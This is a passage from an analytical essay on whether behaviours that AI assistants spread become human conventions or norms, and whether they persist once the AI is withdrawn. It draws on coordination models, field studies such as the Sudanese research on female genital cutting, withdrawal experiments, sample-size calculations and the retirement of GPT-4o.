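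The same could happen to translators whose program stops prompting them to disclose machine translation. If most of them stop disclosing it but still think this is wrong, the norm remains even though the behaviour has gone. Disclosure might then return quickly once clients stopped asking for discounts. It would return more slowly if translators had come to think that clients had no right to know.

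A 2018 reply to Southwood and Eriksson objects that they make social norms too moral. It proposes that a social norm exists when people in a group believe that a rule is typical among them and that the group approves of it. Coordination rules can meet this definition, and approval and disapproval affect them in several ways. The reply therefore recommends dropping the sharp line between norms and conventions and returning to something like Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between norms of coordination and norms of cooperation.

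The Imelda's Inn example shows that a convention need not carry a duty. But to make it work, Southwood and Eriksson had to give the friends an unusual horror of obligation, which most real groups lack. Lewis and Sugden are therefore probably right that conventions tend to carry duties, even if Lewis was wrong that they must. Once an AI default has spread through a workplace, we should expect people to blame those who deviate from it, whether or not the pattern needs blame to persist. The deviation test still separates patterns that need blame from those that don't, once human sanctions are set to zero.

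A convention can become a sanction-dependent norm over time, even if people keep behaving the same way. At the design agency, staff say "proof" because a mix-up could send a client the wrong file. Suppose the assistant has gone and new filing software treats "proof" and "master" as the same word, so the stake in matching, k, falls from 3 to 0. If nobody cared which word a colleague used, "proof" would slowly disappear, because the effort of remembering it is still 0.2. But suppose colleagues have come to regard "master" as sloppy, which adds sanctions of strength h = 0.5. With 80% of the staff saying "proof", a person who says it has a net gain of 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the sanctions now keep the word in use.

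### Common behaviour comes to look right

People may also think better of a behaviour just because it is common. Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, ran nine experiments that varied how common altruistic and selfish acts were among the people participants observed. Participants judged both kinds of act as more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when they were common. They also took less time to judge common acts than rare ones.

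Surveys show a similar link outside the laboratory. More than 35,000 people in 31 countries rated how frequent and how justified they thought eight questionable behaviours, such as cheating on taxes, were. According to *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people*, the behaviours that people thought frequent tended to be the ones they thought justified. This doesn't by itself show that frequency changes moral judgement, because people who approve of something may assume that others do it. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas found that participants in their experiments drew inferences in both directions.

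Experiments that control how common a behaviour appears are better evidence. In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs After Receiving Descriptive Norm Information*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) described behaviours to participants as common or uncommon. Across six studies with 2,671 people, this changed both what participants thought others approved of and what they themselves thought was moral.

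If AI defaults work the same way, a default that becomes common could gain support from people who would never have chosen it. AI-written text might strengthen this effect. Suppose most apologies in an office admit fault because an AI assistant drafts them that way, and readers think their colleagues wrote them. The readers may conclude that admitting fault is normal and therefore right. No one appears to have tested this with AI-written text, and the experiments by Lindström and colleagues were about generosity and selfishness, which people already judge morally. People may be less likely to come to see an arbitrary choice, such as a file name, as right or wrong.

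The same tendency makes a costly norm more fragile once people start to abandon it. The formula treats conviction, v, as fixed, but if silence looks less wrong as more translators keep quiet, v falls along with the share who disclose, and so does each remaining translator's readiness to blame the others. A norm could therefore collapse even if it started slightly above the tipping share calculated from translators' original convictions. Lindström and colleagues' computer simulations are consistent with this. When simulated people judged behaviour by how common it was, moral norms stayed stable for a time and then changed suddenly.

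### Female genital cutting as a convention

The most consequential dispute over whether a pattern is a convention concerns female genital cutting, the removal or injury of parts of the external genitals for non-medical reasons. It usually happens to young girls. It has no documented health benefits and can cause severe pain, infection, infertility and death.

In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, the political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) proposed that parents continue infibulation because their daughters' marriages depend on it. He compared it with footbinding in China, which lasted for about a thousand years and then ended in a single generation. If families cut their daughters only because other families expect it of a bride, a family that stops alone hurts its daughter's chances of marriage, but all would stop if enough of them did so together.

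Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and their colleagues set out a simple version of this account in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, a manuscript of the article they published in *Science* in 2015. Some families cut their daughters and want cut wives for their sons, while the others do neither. Families meet at random, and a marriage succeeds only if both follow the same practice. A successful marriage is worth b to each family, and cutting costs c, which includes the girl's pain and the risks to her health. If a share p of families cut, a family that cuts can expect pb − c and a family that doesn't can expect (1 − p)b. The two are equal when

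p = (b + c) / (2b)

This is the tipping share from the earlier formula, with b as the stake in matching and no sanctions or conviction. If a marriage is worth 10 and cutting lowers a family's payoff by 2, the tipping share is 60%. When everyone cuts, each family gets 8, and a family that stopped alone would get 0. But if just over 40% of families stopped together, the rest would do better to stop too, and everyone would end up with 10.

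Development agencies spent millions of dollars a year on programmes based on this reasoning. Their workers persuaded families one community at a time, then held a public festival where those families declared that they had given up cutting. The declaration was supposed to show other families that uncut girls would now find husbands, so that these families would stop out of self-interest.

### What researchers found in Sudan

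Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested the coordination account in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (2015). If families who marry each other have to follow the same practice, either nearly all or almost none of the girls in a community should be cut.

Parents may lie about cutting to anyone they suspect of campaigning against it, so the researchers avoided asking them. Girls in Gezira are usually cut by the summer before they start school. Cutting is almost the only occasion when a young girl has henna on her feet, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. In the summer of 2013, photographers took pictures of the feet of nearly all the girls starting at 45 primary schools, about 2,300 girls. During the usual medical examination, doctors also asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local term for being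 cut.

| If families coordinate on cutting | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Nearly all or nearly no girls in each community are cut | One community had a rate of 100%, and the other 44 had a mixture |
| A gap separates communities with high and low rates | Rates rose smoothly from the lowest community to the highest |
| Adults' attitudes form two clusters, for and against | Attitudes formed one cluster, close to neutral |

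A statistical model that gave each community its own rate of cutting fitted the data far better than one that divided communities into two types. The data on attitudes came from 2,260 adults who took an implicit association test, which measures how readily people connect drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Communities with more cutting had more favourable attitudes towards it, so the test was measuring real differences between communities.

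Efferson and colleagues considered whether a mixed community might contain two groups that don't intermarry, one cutting and one not. They asked 2,458 adults whether their families would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice, and answers were mixed in every community. The researchers also extended their model to let families choose whether to insist on marrying into families with the same practice, and to form separate marriage pools. It still produced no stable mixture within a community. The attitude test also counts against separate groups, since it should have found two clusters wherever such groups existed.

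### How far the findings go

The results rule out the simplest account, in which families differ only in which practice they have settled on, but they don't show that families ignore each other. A stable mixture is possible even if every family would like to match the others. Suppose the value families place on cutting for its own sake, after subtracting its drawbacks, is spread evenly from −2 to +2, and the stake in matching is 1. If half of all families cut, the pressure to match is equal in both directions, so the half with positive values keep cutting. If the share rose to 60%, only 55% would want to cut, and the share would drift back towards half.

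In this invented case, social influence would strengthen a campaign's effect but wouldn't make cutting collapse. If health education lowered every family's value by 0.4, the share that cut would fall directly from 50% to 40%. More families would then stop because cutting was less common, and the share would settle at 30%, doubling the campaign's direct effect.

Being uncut may also affect more than marriage. According to Wander and Shell-Duncan (2020), in *Social norm coordination and readiness to change female genital cutting*, the coordination account attributes the practice to major social disadvantages for uncut women. These could include exclusion by other women, which a question about refusing marriages would not detect. However, the attitude test doesn't depend on marriage, and it showed no sign of two opposed norms.

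A single summer's data also cannot rule out that some communities were in the middle of abandoning the practice. That is an unlikely explanation for 44 communities, because the convention account predicts that change will be quick once it starts.

### The cost of the wrong diagnosis

Some families may cut their daughters because they believe that their religion demands it or that it makes girls feminine. Learning that their neighbours have stopped doesn't remove these private reasons, so a public declaration may not persuade them. The University of Zurich, in its summary of the study, warned that declarations could gather only the families who were already inclined to stop. An agency would then see a large festival, count it as a success and leave, while other families went on cutting their daughters.

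The opposite mistake also does harm. Where marriage prospects do depend on matching, an agency that persuades families privately, one at a time, leaves each to bear the penalty alone. In the numerical example, a persuaded family's payoff would fall from 8 to 0. Efferson told Dewedar, who reported on the study for SciDev.Net, that his team had not tested any interventions and so couldn't say which worked better. The data undermine one argument for declarations, but they don't show that declarations fail.

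An organisation that wants to undo an AI default faces a much smaller version of this choice. A firm that thinks its teams are stuck on Flask might announce a date for everyone to switch. This would work if each developer was only waiting for the others. If most of them prefer Flask whatever the others use, only those who already wanted to leave would switch.

The Sudanese study also suggests comparing variation within teams to variation between them. When teams coordinate on a library, nearly everyone in a team should use the same one, though different teams may use different ones. If about 60% of the people in every team use an AI-favoured phrase, they probably don't keep using it because they need to match each other. Uniformity is weaker evidence that people need to match, because one assistant can push every team towards the same choice even when nobody does. Efferson and colleagues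 didn't have this problem, because no single piece of software had advised all 45 communities.

### Rules that people wrongly think others support

The office staff who took their phone calls in the corridor were wrong about what their colleagues minded. Psychologists call this kind of error pluralistic ignorance. People privately dislike a pattern, or don't care about it, but follow it because they think others support it.

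People can greatly underestimate how many others share their views. In an early survey described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord said he would rent a flat to an unmarried couple, but on average they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A landlord who worried about his reputation might have turned couples away to satisfy colleagues who had no objection. People can hold such mistaken beliefs about others even when their own experience contradicts them.

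Pluralistic ignorance resembles a strong norm because nearly everyone complies and says that breaches would cause offence. An investigator who relies on those answers will estimate a high h and conclude that people have taken over enforcement from the AI. One who asks only about private opinions will estimate h near zero and predict that the pattern is about to end, although people will keep following it as long as they misjudge each other. A gap between what people think and what they believe others think is the sign of pluralistic ignorance. Among the landlords, the gap was between 100% and 50%.

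An unpopular convention, such as answering messages within ten minutes, can look much like a norm that people follow only because they misjudge what their colleagues think, such as taking calls in the corridor. Telling staff what their colleagues think would remove the whole reason for taking calls in the corridor. But someone who replies slowly would still look lazy compared with the others, so she would need them to slow down too.

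AI assistants could create this kind of ignorance without making any false claim. Suppose an assistant drafts a firm's meeting agendas and always opens them with a round in which each person shares a recent success. Everyone finds this tedious, but each assumes the colleague who sent the agenda wanted it. If the firm stops using the assistant, people may keep adding the item by hand out of politeness, because they still think their colleagues want it.

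### Enforcing a rule without believing in it

People sometimes punish others for breaking a rule that they themselves privately reject. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) argued that people do this to show that their own compliance is sincere. Someone who only follows a rule may look like a conformist, and criticising offenders makes them look like a believer. In the experiments, participants who had given in to a group's opinion about wines, or about an academic text, then publicly criticised the one person who disagreed. A further study found that observers took enforcement as a sign of real support.

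False enforcement makes a mistaken belief partly true. In the corridor example, someone who takes a call at her desk discovers that nobody minds if nobody rebukes her. But if a colleague rebukes her to seem considerate, she and everyone who hears it will conclude that the rule has support. That blame is a real sanction and belongs in h, so the pattern can pass the deviation test without the AI even if v is negative for every member of the group.

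This weakens what would otherwise be the best sign that people have made an AI's norm their own, which is that they correct one another without prompting. Translators may rebuke a colleague for hiding machine translation because they care about clients, or because they want their own honesty to look genuine. A translator who believes in disclosure will still think less of that colleague when nobody is watching, whereas a false enforcer will be harsh in a team meeting but lenient in an anonymous rating. Even so, the public rebukes may continue for years, though the norm could fail quickly if translators learned how many of their colleagues had been pretending.

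## How to measure what remains without the AI

A withdrawal study removes or replaces the AI and measures what remains of the shift. This directly tests whether the translators' disclosure norm would survive without the program, which we can't tell from their public rebukes. But an investigator first has to establish that people have changed, and then find out what keeps them to the new pattern.

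### Did people change, or only the text?

AI-written text is now common enough that it could be mistaken for a change in people. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on 10,000 English-language web pages collected in July 2026. They found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of the pages, and on over a third of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. The higher figure may not describe new pages in general because, according to InfoCom's *Pew* (2026), a Greek report on the study, only about 10% to 15% of the pages in each sample carried such a date, and they were not a random selection.

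On these dated pages, a set of words that AI favours, including "delve", "key" and "significant", rose from about 12 uses per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026. This could have happened without anyone changing their vocabulary. If people still used these words 12 times per 10,000 and AI wrote 35% of the text, an AI rate of about 52 per 10,000 would account for the whole rise, because 0.65 × 12 + 0.35 × 52 = 26.

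To detect a change in people, an investigator needs material that an AI is unlikely to have written, such as supervised exams, handwritten notes or the unscripted podcasts used to track the word "delve". Filtering out AI text with a detector is less reliable, because detectors can miss text that a person wrote and an AI polished.

The change must also have begun after the AI was introduced. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) describes a case from Kaggle, a website where programmers compete to solve the same problems. Programs that use random numbers often start from a "seed", a number that lets other people reproduce the results. Almost any seed will do, but many programmers choose 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. About 42% of programs with a seed used 42 when ChatGPT came out, and 92% did in May 2026.

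The share had already been growing by about 0.3 points a month, which would have taken it to roughly 56% by May 2026. Only 36 of the 50 points could therefore be an AI-induced shift, though a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 50 to AI. The use of 42, which Burtch calls a convention, isn't one in Lewis's sense because programmers gain nothing by using the same seed as strangers. Many of them may have just left the choice to an assistant.

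### The dispute over homogenised writing

Researchers disagree about whether language models are making people write and think alike, partly because they measure different things. The review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that the models risk standardising language, perspectives and reasoning. It describes a feedback loop in which people absorb the patterns that models already tend to produce.

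Some of the best evidence on writing style comes from Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. They measured how much texts varied in complexity, using features such as the range of vocabulary. After ChatGPT's release, this variation declined in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. It was already declining in the abstracts, but began to fall nearly three times as fast.

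These results don't show that people write more alike when they write without AI. In a separate test, having language models polish texts written before ChatGPT reduced the variation by 21% to 50%. Suppose a fifth of authors have an AI polish their work, which halves the variation among their texts but leaves average complexity the same. Variation among all the texts would then fall by 10%, even if every author's unaided writing was as distinctive as before.

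A faulty measure can also create a false trend. Many studies compare the meanings of texts using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers. An earlier study used them on 6.06 million comments from two political forums on Reddit and found that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' changed much less. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, traced most of this difference to comment length.

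The embeddings in that study made longer comments look more alike, whatever they were about. Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. This change in length looked like a trend towards diversity that suddenly ended when ChatGPT arrived. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length and still got 81% of the reported difference. When they compared only comments of similar length, they found no reliable difference between the two groups.

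The corrected data showed a real convergence, but it came too early for ChatGPT to be the cause. In the conservative forum, a measure of the distance between left-wing and right-wing users' comments fell by 88% between 2019 and 2022, then levelled off.

| What researchers compared | Change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Variation in the complexity of writing | Fell on three platforms, and was already falling on one |
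| Conservatives' and liberals' Reddit comments, ignoring length | Conservatives' comments seemed to become more alike |
| The same comments, allowing for length | No reliable difference between the groups |
| Wording of Kaggle programs | Became more alike |
| Approach taken by Kaggle programs | No detectable change |

The last two rows come from Burtch's analysis of 61,565 programs. Variable names and the code for loading data became more uniform, but the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not. Burtch suggests that programmers specify the method they want and leave the details to the assistant. If so, much of the uniformity would disappear when they wrote those details themselves. But his measure of approach also uses embeddings, so changes in program length could have hidden a trend.

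Other evidence suggests that meaning can converge too. Western Standard's *AI now writes a third of the internet's new content* quotes a 2026 study that linked the growth of AI text online to lower "semantic diversity". The study included AI-generated websites, so its finding may reflect what AI writes rather than what people think. There is good evidence that AI makes the texts people produce with it more uniform, but these studies don't show that people think more alike once they stop using it.

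### Asking what holds the pattern up

Once an investigator has found a change in people, Bicchieri's account of norms suggests asking them two questions. Would you still do this if others stopped, and would you still do it if nobody cared whether you did?

| If others stopped | If nobody minded | Likely support |
|---|---|---|
| Would continue | Would continue | Conviction, habit or private benefit |
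| Would stop | Would continue | Convention |
| Would stop | Would stop | Sanctions by others who follow the rule |
| Would continue | Would stop | Sanctions by someone else, such as a client, an employer or an AI |

If a person would stop following a practice if nobody minded, the investigator should ask whose reaction matters to that person. The AI's prompts end when it is removed, but a client may still disapprove.

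These questions can make a costly norm look like a convention. A housemate who pays into the common pot out of fairness might stop if the others did, but keep paying even if nobody would mind them stopping. A driver would give the same answers about keeping right. The deviation test distinguishes the two cases because only the housemate would gain by stopping alone.

People may also be unable to explain their own behaviour, like the participants who picked up a chatbot's words without noticing. Short invented scenarios partly avoid this problem. Each participant reads one randomly chosen scenario about a translator and predicts what the translator will do. The scenarios differ in whether nearly all of the translator's colleagues disclose or nearly all keep quiet, and in whether those colleagues care about disclosure.

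Suppose 80% of participants predict disclosure when colleagues mind nondisclosure and 35% when they don't, while the number of colleagues who disclose makes little difference. That would suggest that sanctions support the norm. But these predictions are still guesses about imaginary people, with the same weakness as the survey about daycare fines.

### Ways to remove the AI

A withdrawal study is most informative if it assigns people at random to one of three conditions. Some never use the AI, some use it throughout, and some use it and then lose it. The share of the shift that remains is

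(result after losing it − result without ever having it) / (result while keeping it − result without ever having it)

Suppose 30% of translators disclose if they have never had the program, 75% do while they have it, and 60% do two months after losing it. The share of the shift that remains is (60 − 30) / (75 − 30), or two-thirds. Without the people who never had the program, the investigator would see disclosure drop from 75% to 60% but wouldn't know how much of the shift was left.

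A fourth condition could keep the program's help with translation but remove its thanks and prompts. This would show whether disclosure had depended on the program's sanctions or on the work it saved.

The study has to run long enough for a norm to collapse, since contributions in Zurich took eight rounds to reach their lowest point. It should also look only at new work, not at old settings and templates.

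Researchers can also use events that they didn't arrange.

| Event | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | What the AI was producing by itself | Whether a norm would fade over several weeks |
| National ban | What happens when whole groups lose an AI together | Whether something else in that country caused the change |
| Staggered model change | What happens when an AI stops doing one particular thing | What would remain without any AI |

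An AI outage gives people no time to prepare. If a courteous line disappears from a firm's emails within an hour of the outage, the assistant was probably writing it. But most outages are short, and people may put off their work until the AI returns. They have little reason to abandon a norm in the meantime.

Italy provided a longer test in spring 2023. Its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. Researchers can compare people's behavior in Italy with behavior in similar countries over the same period. However, ChatGPT had been out for only four months, which left little time for it to start conventions. Some Italians could still reach it through a VPN that hid their location. Because only one country was affected, the effects of anything else that changed in Italy that month could be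 mistaken for effects of the ban.

When a company updates its assistant for some customers before others, researchers can compare the two groups on the same day. The comparison is most convincing if the company chooses the order at random. For example, if the new version no longer praises people for admitting mistakes, the comparison can show whether its users admit fewer. But updates often change several things at once, which makes it hard to know which change caused a difference.

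The new model may also have much the same influence as the old one. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the same creative tasks to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Newer models from different companies gave more similar answers than older ones did, especially when asked for unusual uses for everyday objects. Patel and colleagues didn't control for answer length, so the size of this trend is uncertain. Still, people who switch to another company's assistant may keep getting similar suggestions, so a pattern that persists after the switch might still depend on AI.

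### "When ChatGPT is gone"

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran a small randomised withdrawal study with 61 university students. On each of seven days, the students had three minutes to list creative uses for an object such as a brick. They also proposed new features for a product, such as virtual-reality glasses, with no time limit.

All 61 students worked without ChatGPT on the first and last days. On the five days between, 31 used it and 30 did not. On day 30, all of them listed uses for a sponge without it. People who didn't know which students had used ChatGPT rated the 3,302 ideas and 427 product proposals.

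The table gives results for the lists of uses. Novelty is the total score for a student's ideas. Similarity is an embedding measure of how alike the students' answers were, where higher means more alike.

| | Novelty, ChatGPT group | Novelty, others | Similarity, ChatGPT group | Similarity, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, nobody used ChatGPT | 8.8 | 7.5 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Day 6, one group used it | 39.8 | 14.8 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
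| Day 7, nobody used it | 17.6 | 13.0 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Day 30, nobody used it | Figures conflict | Figures conflict | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that after the students lost ChatGPT, their ideas remained more alike but their creativity returned to baseline. The evidence on creativity is less clear. With about 30 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. On day 7, the ChatGPT group still scored higher for novelty, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For day 30, one table shows almost equal novelty scores, while another shows a significant advantage for the ChatGPT group.

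The similarity result is also uncertain. The gap between the groups averaged 0.13 on the days with ChatGPT, then fell to 0.03 on day 7 and rose to 0.06 on day 30. It is odd for a leftover effect to double after three more weeks. The sponge may have prompted different kinds of ideas than the earlier objects did, or the students may have used ChatGPT for other things during the month.

The number of comparisons can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Thirty students form 435 pairs, but each student is in 29 of them, so one unusual student can affect many comparisons. A statistical test that treated every pair as independent would overstate confidence in the result.

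Even a much larger version of this study couldn't reveal a convention. The students worked alone and gained nothing by matching each other's answers, so k in the formula was zero. If ChatGPT left them with similar ideas about sponges, the cause was probably memory or habit. To test for a convention, researchers would need to have people work together on a task where they benefit from matching each other, then take the AI away from the whole group. If all 31 ChatGPT users had worked as one group, they would have provided only one example of a convention surviving or collapsing.

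### How many people and groups a study needs

Suppose an investigator wants to detect a remaining effect of 0.25 standard deviations. She uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a comparison between two equal groups of individuals, or "arms", the number of people needed in each is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.25² ≈ 251

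The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect an effect half as large, she would need four times as many people.

This calculation works for a private habit, but a study of a convention has to assign whole groups at random to keep or lose the assistant. If half the staff at the design agency lost the assistant, they would still say "proof" because the other half did. The two halves would look the same, even if the word would disappear once everyone lost the assistant.

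People in the same group tend to behave alike, so each additional person provides less new information. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of all variation that comes from differences between groups. With m people in each group and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the investigator has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 4.8. Each arm needs about 1,205 people, or 61 groups, whereas Liu and colleagues had 61 people in their entire study.

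| People in each group | People needed per arm | Groups needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 452 | 91 |
| 20 | 1,205 | 61 |
| 100 | 5,221 | 53 |

Making the groups larger soon stops helping much. Going from 20 to 100 people per group more than quadruples the total number of people but reduces the number of groups needed by only eight, and no group size would bring that number below 51.

A correlation of 0.2 may also be too low for a convention. Groups should keep the pattern if they are above the tipping share and lose it if they are below, so people in the same group could end up behaving almost identically. If every group kept or dropped the pattern completely, the correlation would be 1 and each arm would need 251 groups.

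The investigator should therefore look at each group's result as well as the average. If half the agencies still say "proof" and the other half have gone back to "master", the average rate of saying "proof" is 50%, which doesn't describe any of the agencies.

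## Whether retraining or retiring a model reverses the shift

Suppose the managers of the design agency want their old word, "master", back. The company that makes the assistant could retire the model, retrain it to be neutral between "master" and "proof", or retrain it to favour "master". Whether any of these works depends on how many of the staff already say "proof" and how much of what they read comes from the assistant.

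### How hard an AI has to push

As before, the stake in matching colleagues is 3 and the effort of remembering the newer word costs 0.2. With 80% of the staff saying "proof", the net gain from saying it is therefore

D = 1.6 + m

where m is what the assistant adds. Retiring the model and making it neutral both set m to zero, so a typical person is still better off by 1.6 if she says "proof". If the retrained assistant makes "master" worth an extra 1, m is −1 and "proof" still wins by 0.6. The push has to exceed 1.6 before anyone has a reason to switch alone.

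Costly norms give way more easily. The table adds the translators' disclosure norm, again with 80% of people complying.

| | D if the AI is retired or neutral | D if the AI pushes the other way by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared term | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Disclosure, weak human sanctions | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| Disclosure, strong human sanctions | 0.3 | −0.7 |

Retraining the translation program to discourage disclosure could therefore destroy a norm that would have survived the program's retirement. Retiring the program may not restore people's earlier attitudes, just as lateness reportedly stayed high after daycare centres stopped fining late parents.

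The agency could also reduce the share of staff who say "proof", which is now sixteen of twenty. If it hired eleven people who say "master", the share would drop to 52%, just below the tipping share of 53%, and the sixteen would have reason to go back to "master". An assistant that pushed for "master" by 1 would raise the tipping share to 70%, and three such hires would be enough.

The push can be temporary. When 80% of people use "proof", a push of 2 makes it the worse choice by 0.4, and the disadvantage grows as people switch. Once the share using "proof" is below 53%, the company can make the assistant neutral and "master" will keep spreading. If the company stops pushing at 60%, "proof" will recover.

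### When the AI writes much of the text

As in the school files, staff who search shared job notes have to match the assistant's notes as well as each other's, so the visible share is what matters to them.

Suppose that at another agency the assistant writes 35% of the notes and always uses "proof", while people use it in 40% of the notes they write. The visible share of "proof" is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.61. This is above the tipping share, so people have reason to adopt the word, although they still use "master" in most of their own notes. The table shows what each intervention would do, ignoring any effort saved by the assistant's suggestions.

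| What happens to the assistant | Visible share of "proof" | D |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 61% | 0.46 |
| The company retires it | 40% | −0.80 |
| It uses each word half the time | 43.5% | −0.59 |
| It always uses "master" | 26% | −1.64 |

Here, retiring the assistant reverses the shift only if the company does it before "proof" appears in 53% of people's own notes. While the assistant writes 35% of the notes, the word spreads among people once it appears in more than 28% of theirs.

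Retirement also works slowly, because the assistant's old notes stay in the files. If people keep using "proof" in 40% of their notes, the word will keep its advantage until new notes make up about 37% of what staff read. An agency that checked after a month might wrongly conclude that retirement had failed.

The calculation assumes that matching the assistant's notes matters as much as matching a colleague's. If it mattered half as much, the effective share would be 52.7% instead of 61%. That is slightly below the exact tipping share of 53.3%, so "proof" would already be declining while the assistant was still running.

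### How large a minority has to be

People usually know only what the last few people they dealt with did, not what the whole group does, so a convention can be easier to overturn than the formula suggests.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired people at random, and both members of each pair typed a name for the same face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers joined it and always used a different one.

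Confederates failed to establish the new name in groups where they made up 21% of the members or less. On average, only 6% of the other members were using it at the end, and everyone who had adopted it earlier had gone back to the old one. In groups where confederates made up 25% or more, most members adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

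A quarter of a group can change the convention for everyone because people's memories are short. Suppose someone uses whichever name most of her last twelve partners used. If a quarter of the group always uses the new name, the chance that at least seven of those twelve did is about 1.4%. If a fifth of the group uses it, the chance is only 0.4%. Everyone faces this chance every round, and each person who switches raises it for the rest. Centola and colleagues found that a model of this type, with a memory of 9 to 13 encounters, correctly predicted 80% of people's choices.

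Suppose everyone at the agency says "proof", including an assistant that writes 35% of the notes, and the company then retrains the assistant to always use "master". The visible share of "proof" falls to 65%, which gives it an advantage of 0.7 under the formula. The experiment suggests that "master" might still replace "proof" if people choose their word based on the last dozen notes they read.

Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold can vary. In their model, the minority needed is larger when people have longer memories, though it stays well below half. Participants also had no attachment to the name they were giving up. Their model suggests that a bias towards the established name would raise the threshold only slightly, but the researchers didn't test this on people.

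In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) studied norms that people gradually stop liking. Participants weighed the benefit of abandoning a norm against the disadvantage of differing from others. The researchers used a threshold model, in which a person's willingness to deviate depends on how many others already have (VoxEU, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*). The model accurately predicted tipping in 96% of the experimental societies.

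When participants themselves set the penalty for differing, they set it too high, and norms that harmed them persisted. The agency's staff could make the same mistake by correcting colleagues who say "master", even if most of the staff would like the old word back. In that case, the managers might achieve more by asking people to stop correcting each other than by having the software retrained.

### Sweden changes sides

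The formula shows how to weaken a convention gradually, but a group can also replace one all at once. Swedes used to drive on the left, and about 83% of voters in a 1955 referendum wanted to keep it that way, but Parliament later decided to switch. Before dawn on 3 September 1967, the few drivers allowed on the roads stopped, moved to the right and waited until five o'clock to set off again.

The public date worked because it changed all drivers' expectations of each other at the same time, which was enough to overcome the majority's preference for driving on the left.

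An AI could make the same kind of announcement. If the assistant told the whole agency that job notes would use "master" from Monday, it wouldn't have to praise or penalise anyone. Each person would have reason to switch as long as she expected to see "master" in more than 47% of the notes she had to match. An unannounced update to the assistant wouldn't create that expectation, even if it changed the same number of suggestions.

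### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, the best-known retirement of an AI model, set off a protest by people who had become attached to it. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it ChatGPT's default model. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users, but restored it for paying users within days after many objected. When OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. That week, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users were in revolt, partly because they found the newer model cold.

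Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 #keep4o posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something close to one, and about 13% described depending on it, for example in creative work. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Users in this sample gave similar reasons for keeping the model, and also questioned whether the replacement was adequate and whether OpenAI had handled the change reasonably.

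These posts are good evidence that some people valued GPT-4o and felt its loss. Their attachment isn't a convention, because how much a person enjoys talking to GPT-4o doesn't depend on whether her neighbours use it too. The posts also don't show that GPT-4o changed anyone's values, or that such a change outlasted the model. A woman who came to believe, after many talks with GPT-4o, that she owed her brother no apology could still believe it while using GPT-5. To detect this, a researcher would have had to question her before, during and after her use of GPT-4o, as researchers did on a small scale with the 61 students who lost ChatGPT.

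The posts Lai studied also came from only 381 accounts, all in English and on one platform, and people may dramatise their feelings in public. Users' complaints about the models' behaviour had gone untested for months, since *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports finding no earlier published study that had measured them.

A better study would still have struggled, because few users lost GPT-4o cleanly:

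- From September 2025, ChatGPT could move an emotional conversation to another model partway through, whichever model the user had picked. Some people therefore lost part of what they liked months before the official date.
- By February 2026, those who still used GPT-4o had turned down newer models for half a year, so they were unlike most of its former users.
- Wu notes that a fixed version from November 2024 was still on OpenAI's list for software developers in 2026, so the model hadn't disappeared altogether.

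A forced retirement may also strengthen the pattern it is meant to end. Lai found that posts describing the removal as a loss of choice were more likely to frame the protest as a matter of rights. This is only an association, and people who already cared about rights may have been more inclined to describe the removal that way. But if people defend a pattern because a company took it away from them, their conviction, v in the formula, rises as m falls to zero.

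### What a successor inherits

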